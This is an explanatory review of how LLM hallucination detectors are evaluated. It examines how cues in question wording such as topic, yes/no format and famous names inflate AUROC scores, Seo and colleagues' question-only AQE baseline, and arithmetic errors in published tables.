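# Testing Hallucination Detectors on Questions with Few Surface Cues

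## Hallucination detectors, their scores, and cues in the wording of questions

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it, without checking facts. When a user asks for a date that the model never stored, it will usually produce some date anyway, in the same tone as a correct one. A hallucination is a factually wrong answer that a model gives as if it were right. Some authors also use the word for other errors, such as claims in a summary that are not in the source document. A hallucination detector is any method that scores how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. An application can use the score to hold back doubtful answers or pass them to a person.

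Published detectors often do well on standard question sets, but it is not always clear why. A detector may be using information about the model, such as the absence of the fact needed to answer the question. It may also be using the question's topic, for example if the question is about history and the model is bad at history. The topic is then a surface cue, meaning a feature of the text that correlates with right or wrong answers in a dataset but doesn't show whether the model has stored the fact. Format, length and a named year can also be surface cues.

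### How a detection experiment runs

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues ran a fairly typical experiment in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the multiple-choice options). Four small open models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters each, answered every question, and another language model marked each answer right or wrong.

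That mark is the correctness label, and it applies to one model's answer rather than to the question. On TriviaQA, Ministral 8B answered 71.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3 4B answered 52.3% correctly, so their labels must differ on at least 19% of the questions.

Phillips and colleagues then split the items, using 70% for training, 15% for setting thresholds and 15% for testing. Detectors that need training learn from the labeled training items. They score the test answers without the labels, and the experimenters then compare the scores with the labels.

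The usual measure for that comparison is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half, so, as Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes it out:

AUROC = P(score of right answer > score of wrong answer) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal)

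Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size.

### Confidence scores, repeated answers and probes

The detectors that need the least computation use a confidence score, a number derived from the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words. Phillips and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the words in the answer, which the model computes anyway. Such a score can be low even when the model puts most of its probability on one answer, because that probability can be split among several wordings.

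Other detectors ask the same question several times, with more randomness in the choice of words, and check whether the answers match. The premise, according to *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), is that made-up answers vary more between samples than answers the model has learned. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, describe two well-known versions. SelfCheckGPT compares the original answer with the repeats for factual consistency. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures the spread over groups as −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. With ten answers, the entropy is 0 if they all mean the same and log 2, about 0.69, if they split evenly between two meanings. The method fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer every time. Phillips and colleagues found many such cases with Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, where right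 and wrong answers clustered at an entropy of zero.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is correct. A hidden state is a long vector of numbers that the model computes at each layer and each position in the text; in LLaMA-3-8B, it has 4,096 entries. The probe is trained on these vectors and the matching correctness labels. It is often a logistic regression, which learns one weight per entry and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the answer is correct. Training favors any pattern in the vector that correlates with the label, so if the question's topic correlates with the label and is easy to recover from the vector, the probe will use it.

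Averaged over the four models, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.65 for the confidence score of Phillips and colleagues, 0.83 for semantic entropy and 0.80 for the probe. The order varied by model, with semantic entropy ahead on Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against the probe's 0.81) and the probe ahead on Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84). With about 150 test answers per model and question set, resampling moved most of these AUROCs by 0.03 to 0.06, so small differences between detectors mean little. The comparison had no question-only baseline, which would predict the correctness label from the question text without using anything from the model, so the scores don't show how much of the probe's 0.80 came from the questions.

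Detectors also differ in when they can be applied. The probe of Phillips and colleagues reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model starts its answer. This is called hallucination prediction. Semantic entropy needs finished answers. A probe can also read the hidden state at the end of an answer, which reflects what the model wrote. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, fitted probes at both points in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. On MedQA, a set of clinical exam questions, the AUROC was 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it. On BBH, a collection of general reasoning tasks, it was 0.81 before and 0.92 after.

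### How a detector that only receives the topic reaches 0.75

A hypothetical model answers 100 science questions and 100 history questions. It gets 80 of the science questions and 30 of the history questions right. The detector sees only the topic, so it gives every science answer the same high score and every history answer the same low score. With 110 right answers and 90 wrong ones, there are 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to rank.

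| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Number of pairs | Result for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | History | 80 × 70 = 5,600 | Win |
| Science | Science | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | Tie |
| History | History | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | Tie |
| History | Science | 30 × 20 = 600 | Loss |

The detector ranks 5,600 pairs correctly and ties on 3,700, so its AUROC is (5,600 + 1,850) / 9,900 = 0.75. Every pair within science or within history is a tie, so the detector does no better than chance at picking which of two answers in the same subject to trust.

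Bulut gives the general form of this arithmetic. Let λ be the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. Then

pooled AUROC = λ · (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC between groups)

Bulut's groups are single problems, but the same algebra applies to topics. Here λ is 3,700 / 9,900, or 0.37. The within-topic part is 0.5, and the between-topic part is 5,600 / 6,200, or 0.90. An appendix to *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical machine learning, gives the two-group version, with the four kinds of pair separated as in the table. For the same reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports pooled AUROC only for completeness.

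This can happen even if a detector doesn't receive the topic explicitly. A confidence score that is simply higher on science than on history will get many of the same 5,600 wins.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a real case much like the invented one. RAGTruth is a dataset of model outputs on three tasks, where a hallucination is a departure from the documents supplied with the prompt. Human annotators marked 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's outputs from structured data as hallucinated, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Their one-line rule, which predicts "hallucinated" for every output written from structured data and "not hallucinated" for the rest, scored 0.71. Published detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on the same data. One version of ReDeEP,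 a detector that uses the model's attention and other internal signals, had an AUROC of 0.73 when the tasks were pooled, but only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 within the three tasks.

This leaves very little reason in the pooled figure to think that ReDeEP works other than by recognising the task, without proving that it does work that way. Recognising the task from inside the model is certainly possible, since a probe that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on hidden states ranked every structured-data prompt (these are in JSON) above all the others.

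### Question-side and model-side information

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) distinguishes question-side from model-side information, which helps classify these cases. Question-side information can be read from the question alone, such as its topic or whether it calls for a yes-or-no answer, and is the same whichever model answers. Model-side information depends on the particular model, such as whether it has stored the fact or how strongly it leans towards one answer. The hidden state at the end of a question contains both, mixed in the same vector.

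A topic detector has in a sense learned something about the model, namely that it is weak at history, but it learned this from the labels of other answers. For the question at hand it uses only the word "history", and it would give the same score to an answer from a model with the opposite strengths. If a second model got 30 science questions and 80 history questions right, the detector from the example would win 600 pairs, tie 3,700, and score 0.25. Seo and colleagues point out that a model may be poor at history and still have plenty stored about Abraham Lincoln, and a detector that relies on topics will flag the Lincoln answer anyway.

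They also argue for testing before the answer exists, because once a detector can read the answer, the task may become reading comprehension over the question and answer. That is a fair reason to choose prediction when the aim is to isolate model-side information, though results from Alkiek and colleagues suggest that the state after the answer is a much better guide to whether the answer is right.

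### Cues in common question sets

Most of the known cues come from a catalogue that Seo and colleagues compiled by going through datasets in common use.

The most obvious cue is a question's topic. ParaRel is a set of short factual prompts in 31 domains. When LLaMA-3-8B answered ParaRel's training questions, the share of correct answers in each domain tended towards 0 or 1 rather than one half, so a prompt's domain is already a good predictor of its label.

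Yes/no questions are easier to get right because a guess is correct half the time. In Mintaka, a set of crowd-written trivia questions, LLaMA-3-8B got 73% of the yes/no questions right and 40% of those that ask for a number. A detector can raise its score just by labeling every answer to a yes/no question as correct.

Time-dependent wording has the opposite effect. The answer to "How old is Barack Obama?" changes every year, and language models handle time poorly, so a detector can safely give such questions lower scores.

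Some questions have no right answer. If someone asks a model "What color do you like?" and it replies "Blue", the grader must either count any sensible reply as right or decide that a model cannot have a favourite colour and count every reply as wrong. Either convention gives all such questions the same label. The SelfAware dataset builds in such a convention by labelling "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every model, regardless of size, so one can sort its questions correctly just by reading them.

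Some questions have several right answers, but the dataset accepts only one. A ParaRel question asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the accepted answer is "physics", so a model that correctly replies "mathematics" is marked wrong. This is worse than the other cues because the label is false, and a detector that learns to flag answers to every "field of work" question gets credit for reproducing the dataset's mistakes. Careful wording can prevent this. For example, a Mintaka question asks for the director of *Goodfellas* who also attended New York University's film school, which leaves one answer.

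Prompt length is another cue. In an experiment on programming tasks, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone scored 0.66 at predicting whether the model's code would pass its tests, while a probe on the hidden state scored 0.88.

Seo and colleagues expect that more cues remain undiscovered, so they built the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), which measures the total effect of all cues without a list of them.

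### When the mix of questions changes

The score of a detector that has learned topics depends on the mix of topics in the test. Suppose the invented model is now tested on 180 science questions and 20 history questions, with the same accuracy in each topic as before. The topic detector's score drops from 0.75 to 0.62, although neither the model nor the detector has changed. On history questions alone, the score drops to 0.5.

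Comparisons between detectors can reverse in the same way. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) reanalysed scores from 35 detection methods on 11,019 answers that one model, Stable LM 2 12B, gave to questions from four tasks. They found 66 comparisons in which one method beat another within every task but lost on some mix of the four. All 66 reversals disappeared after they rescaled each method's scores to have the same distribution in every task, which suggests that differences between tasks caused the reversals. They searched for mixes that produced reversals, so the count does not measure how often a user would encounter one.

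Moving to a new dataset is a harsher test because much more changes than the proportions. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested RAGTruth-tuned detectors on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the detectors' overall scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.55.

Cues in a question's wording can still help a service that wants to send hard questions to a bigger model or ask the user to rephrase, since it can use any signal that predicts errors in its own traffic. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, related the wording of 369,837 questions to the errors of GPT-4o. In their statistical model, questions that lacked specificity had 2.4 times the odds of a riskier rating, while clearly answerable questions had about a third of the odds of those that were not. These are correlations, and Watson and colleagues report that they could compare otherwise similar questions for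 only some features, including lack of specificity. The results still give a reasonable basis for rewriting vague questions before sending them to a model.

A detector can use cues in the question to predict hallucinations, so its score alone doesn't show that it has picked up information from the model's own state. Alkiek and colleagues' probe, applied before the answer, scored 0.81 on BBH and 0.63 on MedQA. A separate text classifier that they trained on the questions alone scored 0.74 and 0.53. The probe scored much higher on BBH than on MedQA, but it beat the text classifier by less on BBH (0.07) than on MedQA (0.10). Even these gaps may not come entirely from the model's state, because a better text classifier might close part of them.

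## Measuring how much the question alone gives away

The text classifier that Alkiek and colleagues trained is a question-only baseline. Such checks are older than hallucination detectors. In natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, researchers train "hypothesis-only" models on just the second sentence. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019) adapted the idea to multiple-choice tests, using a model that is given the answer choices but not the question. A score above chance points to a flaw in the dataset, because doing the task properly requires both parts.

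The results of a question-only baseline for hallucinations are less straightforward to interpret, because they can reflect real differences in how hard the questions are.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) proposed a standard baseline of this kind, the AQE, and a way to subtract it from a detector's score. Their paper was titled *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models* in September 2025, but they have since revised it and renamed it *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction*.

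### How to compute the AQE

The calculation uses the same labeled questions as an ordinary probe. First, a text encoder called sBERT turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning. sBERT doesn't write answers, and it is about 350 times smaller than LLaMA-3-8B, with 22.7 million parameters. A classifier then learns to predict from these vectors whether LLaMA-3-8B answered each question correctly. The classifier is a small neural network with the same design as the probe that Seo and colleagues train on LLaMA's hidden states. They train the two separately because the entries in an sBERT vector don't correspond to the entries in a hidden state. The classifier's score on the test questions is the AQE.

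The formula for the model's contribution is then

model-side share ≈ detector's score − AQE

On ParaRel, for example, the probe on LLaMA's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.888 and the AQE was 0.826. The difference, 0.062, is the model-side contribution.

One of the formula's two assumptions is that sBERT captures the same features of the question as the large model does. Seo and colleagues argue that a small encoder can represent simple features, such as the topic, about as well as LLaMA-3-8B. If sBERT misses some features, the AQE is too low and the model gets credit for cues in the question.

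The other assumption is that sBERT has almost no knowledge, so whatever it does have is unrelated to what LLaMA has stored. If this is false, the AQE is too high, because the baseline would be using sBERT's knowledge to predict LLaMA's, and the formula would count that as a property of the question.

### Scores on six question sets

Seo and colleagues computed the AQE on ParaRel, Mintaka, HotpotQA, HaluEval, SimpleQuestions and Explain. HotpotQA's questions come with reference documents, but the researchers left the documents out so that the model had to answer from memory. The questions in HaluEval and SimpleQuestions also call for short factual answers. The researchers created Explain themselves to request longer answers. Each prompt in it is "Please give me an explanation about" followed by a name or title taken from Mintaka.

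| Question set | AQE as AUROC | AQE as accuracy | Share of the larger class | Accuracy minus that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 73.3% | 54.3% (right) | +19.0 points |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 72.5% | 67.3% (wrong) | +5.2 points |
| Explain | 0.694 | 65.7% | 68.4% (wrong) | −2.7 points |
| HaluEval | 0.684 | 68.6% | 62.5% (wrong) | +6.1 points |
| SimpleQuestions | 0.681 | 82.4% | 80.2% (wrong) | +2.2 points |
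| Mintaka | 0.667 | 63.5% | 55.0% (right) | +8.5 points |

Every AUROC is well above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. ParaRel has the highest, as expected given its lopsided domains. The pattern is similar for LLaMA-3-70B, where the AQE was 0.860 on ParaRel, 0.677 on Explain, 0.658 on Mintaka and 0.638 on HotpotQA.

Seo and colleagues compare accuracy with the share of right answers and conclude that the AQE reflects more than an imbalance between right and wrong. But when most answers are wrong, always predicting "wrong" is a stronger baseline. On Explain, this baseline would be correct 68.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the sBERT classifier. On SimpleQuestions, it would be correct 80.2% of the time, only slightly below the reported accuracy of 82.4%.

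Explain still has an AUROC of 0.694, so the classifier tends to rank right answers above wrong ones, but its cutoff between "right" and "wrong" is poorly placed for a set with so many wrong answers. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff or on the size of the two classes, so it is the better way to report the AQE.

The published numbers also appear to contain copying errors. A second table in the paper lists an AQE of 0.684 and an accuracy of 68.6% for HotpotQA, which are the same as HaluEval's figures. The paper reports model-side shares for the probe of 0.122 on HotpotQA and 0.085 on Mintaka, but subtracting the AQE values listed above gives 0.104 for both.

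Seo and colleagues don't apply the formula to confidence scores. They argue that a single number can't carry information such as the question's topic. This is doubtful, since the invented topic detector that scored 0.75 on science and history questions also gives one number per question. They computed a confidence score from the highest probabilities for the first word of the answer. It scored below the AQE on ParaRel (0.710), Mintaka (0.649) and Explain (0.495), and above it only on HotpotQA (0.749). So on three of the four sets, a tiny encoder with no access to LLaMA predicted LLaMA's errors better than LLaMA's own first-word probabilities did.

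Predicting hallucinations from the question alone is attractive as a product. *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, by Watson, Cho and Srishankar, presents HalluciBot, which estimates from a query alone how likely it is to lead to a hallucination, without running a large language model. A high AQE is useful for this kind of prediction.

### Why the two parts don't add up

AUROC scores don't add, so the detector's score in the formula is not a sum of 0.826 from the question and 0.062 from the model. Two useless sources of information each score 0.5, and a detector that combines them also scores 0.5 rather than 1. Counting from 0.5, the score for guessing, fixes this. The ParaRel probe is then 0.388 above guessing, and the question-only baseline accounts for 0.326 of that. The difference is still 0.062.

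A harder problem is that the question and the model's state can carry the same information. Suppose that, because of this overlap, a detector scores 0.8 using the question alone, 0.8 using the model's state alone, and still 0.8 using both. Subtracting either score from the combined score then gives zero for the other source's contribution.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, deals with this by averaging over the possible orders. Let v(Q) be the score from the question alone, v(M) the score from model-side information alone and v(QM) the score from both, with 0.5 for neither. The model's share is

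½ · [v(QM) − v(Q)] + ½ · [v(M) − 0.5]

The formula of Seo and colleagues is the first bracket without the ½. The question always goes first and gets all of the overlap.

The full version needs v(M), which requires a detector that responds only to model-side information, and none is available. Seo and colleagues consider the confidence score the closest substitute, so the 0.710 they report for it on ParaRel can serve as a rough estimate. The model's share is then ½ · 0.062 + ½ · 0.210 = 0.136, more than twice the original figure, and the question's share is 0.252, for a total of 0.388. The new figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because confidence scores also vary with the topic, but it shows how much the result depends on the order of subtraction.

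Subtraction can also give the model too much credit. For example, a strong leaning towards one answer might suggest that the answer is right on ordinary questions but wrong on questions about popular misconceptions. With equal numbers of each, the question type and the strength of the leaning could each score 0.5 alone but 1 together. The formula would credit the model with the whole gain, even though the leaning is useless to a detector that isn't given the question type.

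A detector can beat the baseline by at most 0.174 on ParaRel but by up to 0.333 on Mintaka, so the same margin is more impressive on ParaRel. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) divides the margin by the room left above the baseline. By this measure, the probe of Seo and colleagues achieves 35% of the possible improvement on ParaRel and 31% on Mintaka, although its plain margin is larger on Mintaka (0.104 against 0.062).

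Another approach is to combine question features and hidden states in one predictor. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) starts from a baseline that already includes question features, then adds hidden states, which raised the score by about 0.05. Its author does not treat this increase as the share of the hidden states' information that is unrelated to difficulty. Similarly, a clear margin over a question-only baseline is evidence that a detector uses something the baseline lacks, but the size of the margin doesn't measure how much model-side information the detector uses.

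### Famous names

The overlap matters most for questions about people, places and works. A model is more likely to have stored Abraham Lincoln's birthplace than a minor state senator's, mainly because its training text mentions Lincoln far more often. Lincoln's fame counts as question-side information because it is the same whichever model answers. A detector that responds to the stored fact will rate the Lincoln question higher, and so will a baseline that only recognizes famous names. The formula attributes all of this shared information to the question. On a set of questions where fame almost entirely determines which facts a model has stored, even a detector that read the model's memory perfectly would beat the baseline by only a small margin.

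Ashuach and colleagues tested how well a question's names and noun phrases alone predict whether a model will answer it correctly. They put these into a fixed sentence, "This text discusses A, B, and C," gave the model that sentence in place of the question, and trained a probe on the resulting hidden states. This probe kept 54% of the original probe's advantage over guessing on Mintaka, 74% on HotpotQA, 75% on TriviaQA and 76% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH result is probably due to words such as "eigenvalue" that reveal the kind of problem. On the grade-school arithmetic of GSM1K, the probe scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

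A probe can get much of its signal on factual questions from the names alone, without the relation that the question asks about. This fits the idea that the probe relies heavily on how famous the names are. It doesn't settle the matter, because the probe still read the model's hidden states, which could reflect either that a name is well known in general or that this particular model has stored a lot about it.

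With sBERT, the error can even be in the opposite direction. An encoder that contains very little factual information may fail to identify the less obvious famous names. The AQE then leaves out part of the effect of fame, and the formula attributes that part to the model.

### What a larger encoder can find

If sBERT misses cues in the question, a model that represents the question better should narrow the gap between the baseline and the probe. An experiment by Ashuach and colleagues tests this with three language models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether each model answered correctly from its own hidden states, from the hidden states of the other two, and from the vectors of an 8-billion-parameter text encoder. The other models and the encoder had processed the same question but had no access to the model whose correctness was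 being predicted.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave only a small advantage over the large text encoder for factual questions. In an extended comparison that added the much larger Qwen-3-32B, a model's own probe ranged from 0.014 behind to 0.021 ahead of the best probe on another model. On Mintaka, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.002 ahead. In the earlier comparison with sBERT on the same dataset, a different probe on the slightly older LLaMA-3-8B was 0.104 ahead. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the difference between these margins is large enough to give good reason to suspect that the AQE understates how much information is available outside the model.

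However, a large language model violates the assumption about knowledge. Gemma has stored many of the same facts as Llama, and pairs of models got the same mark on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe on Gemma's hidden states can therefore predict Llama's errors partly from the facts Gemma has stored. A small encoder may miss cues in the question, while a large one adds knowledge similar to the tested model's, so it is hard to see how any one encoder could avoid both problems.

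Ashuach and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training the probes on all questions but scoring them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own probe did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, closing roughly 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. On mathematics, it had no consistent advantage. They conclude that models have some private information about whether they will get a factual question right.

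The effect is real but very small. The three models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions, averaged over layers, as calculated from the margins and percentages in the extended comparison. Part of the gap may also come from the outside probe doing badly, since the other model's knowledge now points to the wrong label. For example, when Gemma knows a fact and Llama doesn't, a probe on Gemma will tend to predict that Llama gets it right.

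*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) is more negative, concluding that language models have little self-knowledge that helps them predict whether their answers are correct. In its main experiment, one language model learned to predict the correctness of many others from their past records, and it did no worse on other models than on itself. Agreement between models could hide some self-knowledge in that experiment too.

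No single baseline is enough. The AQE takes little compute and has very little knowledge of its own, but it gives only a minimum for what the question reveals, and a better encoder or more training questions may raise that minimum. Simpler baselines are also worth running, such as the one in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) that uses only weighted word counts (TF-IDF). A detector's margin should be calculated against the best question-only baseline anyone has tried on the same items. A comparison with another large language model is also useful, but it belongs in a separate column because that model has knowledge of its own.

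### Does SelfAware test self-knowledge?

Seo and colleagues argue that sorting SelfAware's questions is a reading comprehension task, because the labels are the same for every model. A reader only needs to understand the question "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" to see that it has no known answer.

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced the SelfAware dataset in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks and kept the 1,032 that three annotators independently judged unanswerable. They then added 2,337 answerable questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. Seo and colleagues mistakenly describe SelfAware as containing only unanswerable questions, but their argument doesn't depend on this error.

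The human benchmark in the original paper supports their argument rather well. Yin and colleagues asked two volunteers, who had no access to GPT-4's memory, to judge 100 of the questions. They averaged an F1 score of 84.9, while GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored 75.5. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and balances the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable against the share of unanswerable questions that are flagged. Flagging every question in the full dataset would score 46.9.

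*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looked for directions in a model's internal vectors that separate questions a given passage can answer from questions it can't. The directions found on these reading-comprehension tasks also worked on SelfAware, with F1 scores between 71 and 79, but only with a new threshold chosen for SelfAware. Without it, the scores were between 46 and 57.

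The best defence of SelfAware is that Yin and colleagues built it to score what models write, not to test a probe. Their program compared each reply with 16 reference sentences such as "The answer is unknown" and counted the reply as uncertain if any part of it was similar enough. The labels are the same for every model, but the scores depend on the replies, and they rose with model size and with training to follow instructions. Passing this test takes more than reading comprehension, because a model may recognize an unanswerable question and still make up an answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also uses the dataset to score replies, and reports only how often a model declines to answer the unanswerable questions.

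The defence doesn't extend to the answerable half, because models often seem not to know the answers. GPT-4 answered only 42.6% of these questions correctly and the small text-ada-001 only 2.5%, although Yin and colleagues reasoned that models have probably learned the answers, since all of them are on Wikipedia. When text-ada-001 replies "I'm not sure" to a question it can't answer, the reply is accurate, but SelfAware counts it as an error. *CtrlA* (2024) notes that these questions may also be too hard for a given model to answer with confidence, and replaces them with 50 much simpler ones.

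Seo and colleagues' AQE table doesn't include SelfAware, so a question-only baseline would help to establish how much its wording gives away. Matching questions by meaning should remove some topic cues but may leave differences in style, since the unanswerable questions come from websites where people post their own questions and the answerable ones come from research datasets. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), models given only the question predicted whether it was answerable with over 70% accuracy on two sets of information-seeking questions. Accuracy was 63% on SQuAD 2.0, where crowd workers had written unanswerable questions that closely resemble answerable ones. These accuracies also depend on the balance of classes in each set, but writing unanswerable questions to resemble answerable ones seems a more promising way to remove cues than matching questions from different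 sources.

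## Filtering and regrouping existing question sets

A question-only baseline measures surface cues but leaves them in the data. In the second half of their study, Seo and colleagues removed some of the cues from four question sets and scored the detectors again. They dropped whole types of question, and they regrouped the questions so that a detector trains on some topics and is tested on others. Both methods require questions already tagged by type or topic. Mintaka, HotpotQA and ParaRel have such tags, and Explain takes its names from Mintaka, so it inherits Mintaka's topics.

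### Dropping question types

Mintaka's questions call for five types of answer: an entity (such as a person or a film), a number, a date, a short text, or yes/no. Seo and colleagues removed the yes/no and numerical questions. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy was highest and lowest on these two types, so knowing that a question belonged to either one helped predict its label.

They removed the "comparison" questions from HotpotQA. The answer to these is either yes or no, or one of two options named in the question, so guessing helps as much as it does on Mintaka's yes/no questions.

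The filtered HotpotQA set keeps a question about which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A model must identify the actress as Shirley Temple and then recall that she was Chief of Protocol. The question lists no possible answers, so a guess would almost certainly be wrong. The filter would remove a question such as "Who was born first, Shirley Temple or Judy Garland?" (an invented example), which names both possible answers. Mintaka's filter would also remove a question like "How old is Barack Obama?" because the answer is a number, and this would incidentally remove the question's time cue.

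A type filter leaves the topic cue in place, because the remaining questions still show their topics.

### Keeping topics apart

The second operation is a domain-disjoint split, in which no topic appears in both the training and the test questions. Seo and colleagues randomly chose four of Mintaka's eight topics (books, movies, music and sports) for training and validation, and tested on the other four (history, geography, politics and video games). They made this split after filtering by type, so Mintaka has three versions in all. Explain uses the same division of topics but no type filter, since all its prompts have the same form.

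The regrouping uses an existing division of ParaRel's 31 domains into a group of 15 and a group of 16. The training questions and the original test questions come from the first group, and the regrouped test questions come from the second. If a detector has learned that answers to "field of work" questions are usually marked wrong, that rule won't help it on a test without such questions.

In ParaRel, the split changes only the test questions. In Mintaka and Explain, it also changes the training questions and shrinks the training set. According to the topic counts for Explain, its four training topics contain about 5,400 questions, some of which must go to validation, whereas the original training set had between 7,600 and 8,000. A probe could do somewhat worse just because the training set is smaller.

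### Scores before and after

All figures in this table are AUROCs or differences between AUROCs, and the differences were calculated before rounding. The 8B and 70B columns are for two sizes of LLaMA-3. The AQE is recomputed for each model because the two get different questions wrong.

| Question set and version | AQE, 8B | Probe, 8B | Margin, 8B | AQE, 70B | Probe, 70B | Margin, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
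| HotpotQA, original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 | 0.638 | 0.744 | 0.106 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 | 0.546 | 0.694 | 0.149 |
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 | 0.533 | 0.687 | 0.154 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 0.658 | 0.764 | 0.107 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or numerical questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 | 0.644 | 0.755 | 0.112 |
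| Mintaka, same filter and new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 | 0.588 | 0.710 | 0.123 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.160 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 0.577 | 0.666 | 0.089 |

Every operation lowered both the AQE and the probe's score for both models. On ParaRel, the probe's AUROC fell from nearly 0.9 to about 0.7 when the domains changed.

Seo and colleagues applied the type filter to two datasets, HotpotQA and Mintaka. On HotpotQA, it lowered the AQE most of the way to chance. On Mintaka, it lowered the 8B model's AQE by only 0.026 and the probe's score by 0.014, even though the types it removed had looked like strong cues. Most of what sBERT could use in Mintaka must therefore be in the topics or in cues that nobody has listed.

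The AQE stayed above 0.5 in every version, which Seo and colleagues take as a sign of cues they haven't yet identified or controlled. An obvious candidate is how famous the names in a question are, since this can matter as much in a geography question as in one about books.

### Errors in the published figures

The revised version of the paper has other errors besides the copied figures already mentioned. The table above corrects for the ones that affect the margins.

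The printed 8B margins for the original HotpotQA and Mintaka match what results from subtracting a HaluEval figure instead of each set's own AQE from the main table. For Mintaka, the matching figure is HaluEval's AQE *accuracy* (68.55), subtracted from an AUROC. Two of the printed 70B margins are one point too low. The margin should be 3.9 points rather than 2.9 for the original ParaRel, and 11.2 rather than 10.2 for the type-filtered Mintaka.

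The accuracies by question type are also doubtful. For HotpotQA, they are 84.8% on comparison questions and 68.3% on the rest, so the overall accuracy should lie between the two, but the paper gives 32.7%. For Mintaka, the three question types left after filtering have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 63%, but the overall accuracy on the filtered set is given as 49.7%. Some of these figures may come from different parts of the data, though that could hardly explain the gap on HotpotQA.

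The sBERT classifier's printed AUROC of 0.554 on the filtered HotpotQA is also suspiciously low given its accuracy of 76.0%. Wrong answers make up 70.9% of the set, so the classifier beats a constant prediction of "wrong" by about five points. To do that, it must correctly identify at least 18% of the right answers, which would give an AUROC of about 0.59 even if it ordered everything else at random. With 0.59 as the AQE, the margin after filtering would be 0.14 instead of 0.178.

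The share of wrong answers in the original Explain is 68.4% in one table and 57.7% in another. The lower figure is probably right, because a confidence score that ranked Explain's answers no better than chance had an accuracy of 57.66%, which is what always predicting "wrong" would achieve at that share. If so, the sBERT classifier's accuracy of 65.7% beats always predicting "wrong", which it would not at the higher share.

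None of this changes the direction of the main result, because the drops in the probe's own AUROC don't depend on the AQE. It does affect claims about the margins, some of which differ by only a point or two.

### Does the model's share grow after filtering?

Seo and colleagues report that the margin over the AQE is larger in the refined datasets, and they infer that the probe uses more model-side information when the cues are weaker. If so, filtering would improve the detector as well as the test.

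ParaRel fits the claim, with the 8B margin doubling from 0.062 to 0.128. HotpotQA also fits, even if its AQE after filtering should be nearer 0.59. On Mintaka, the corrected rise after the type filter is 1.2 points, rather than the roughly three points implied by the printed figures. With roughly 2,150 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about one point, and the filtered test set is smaller, so the 1.2-point rise could easily be noise.

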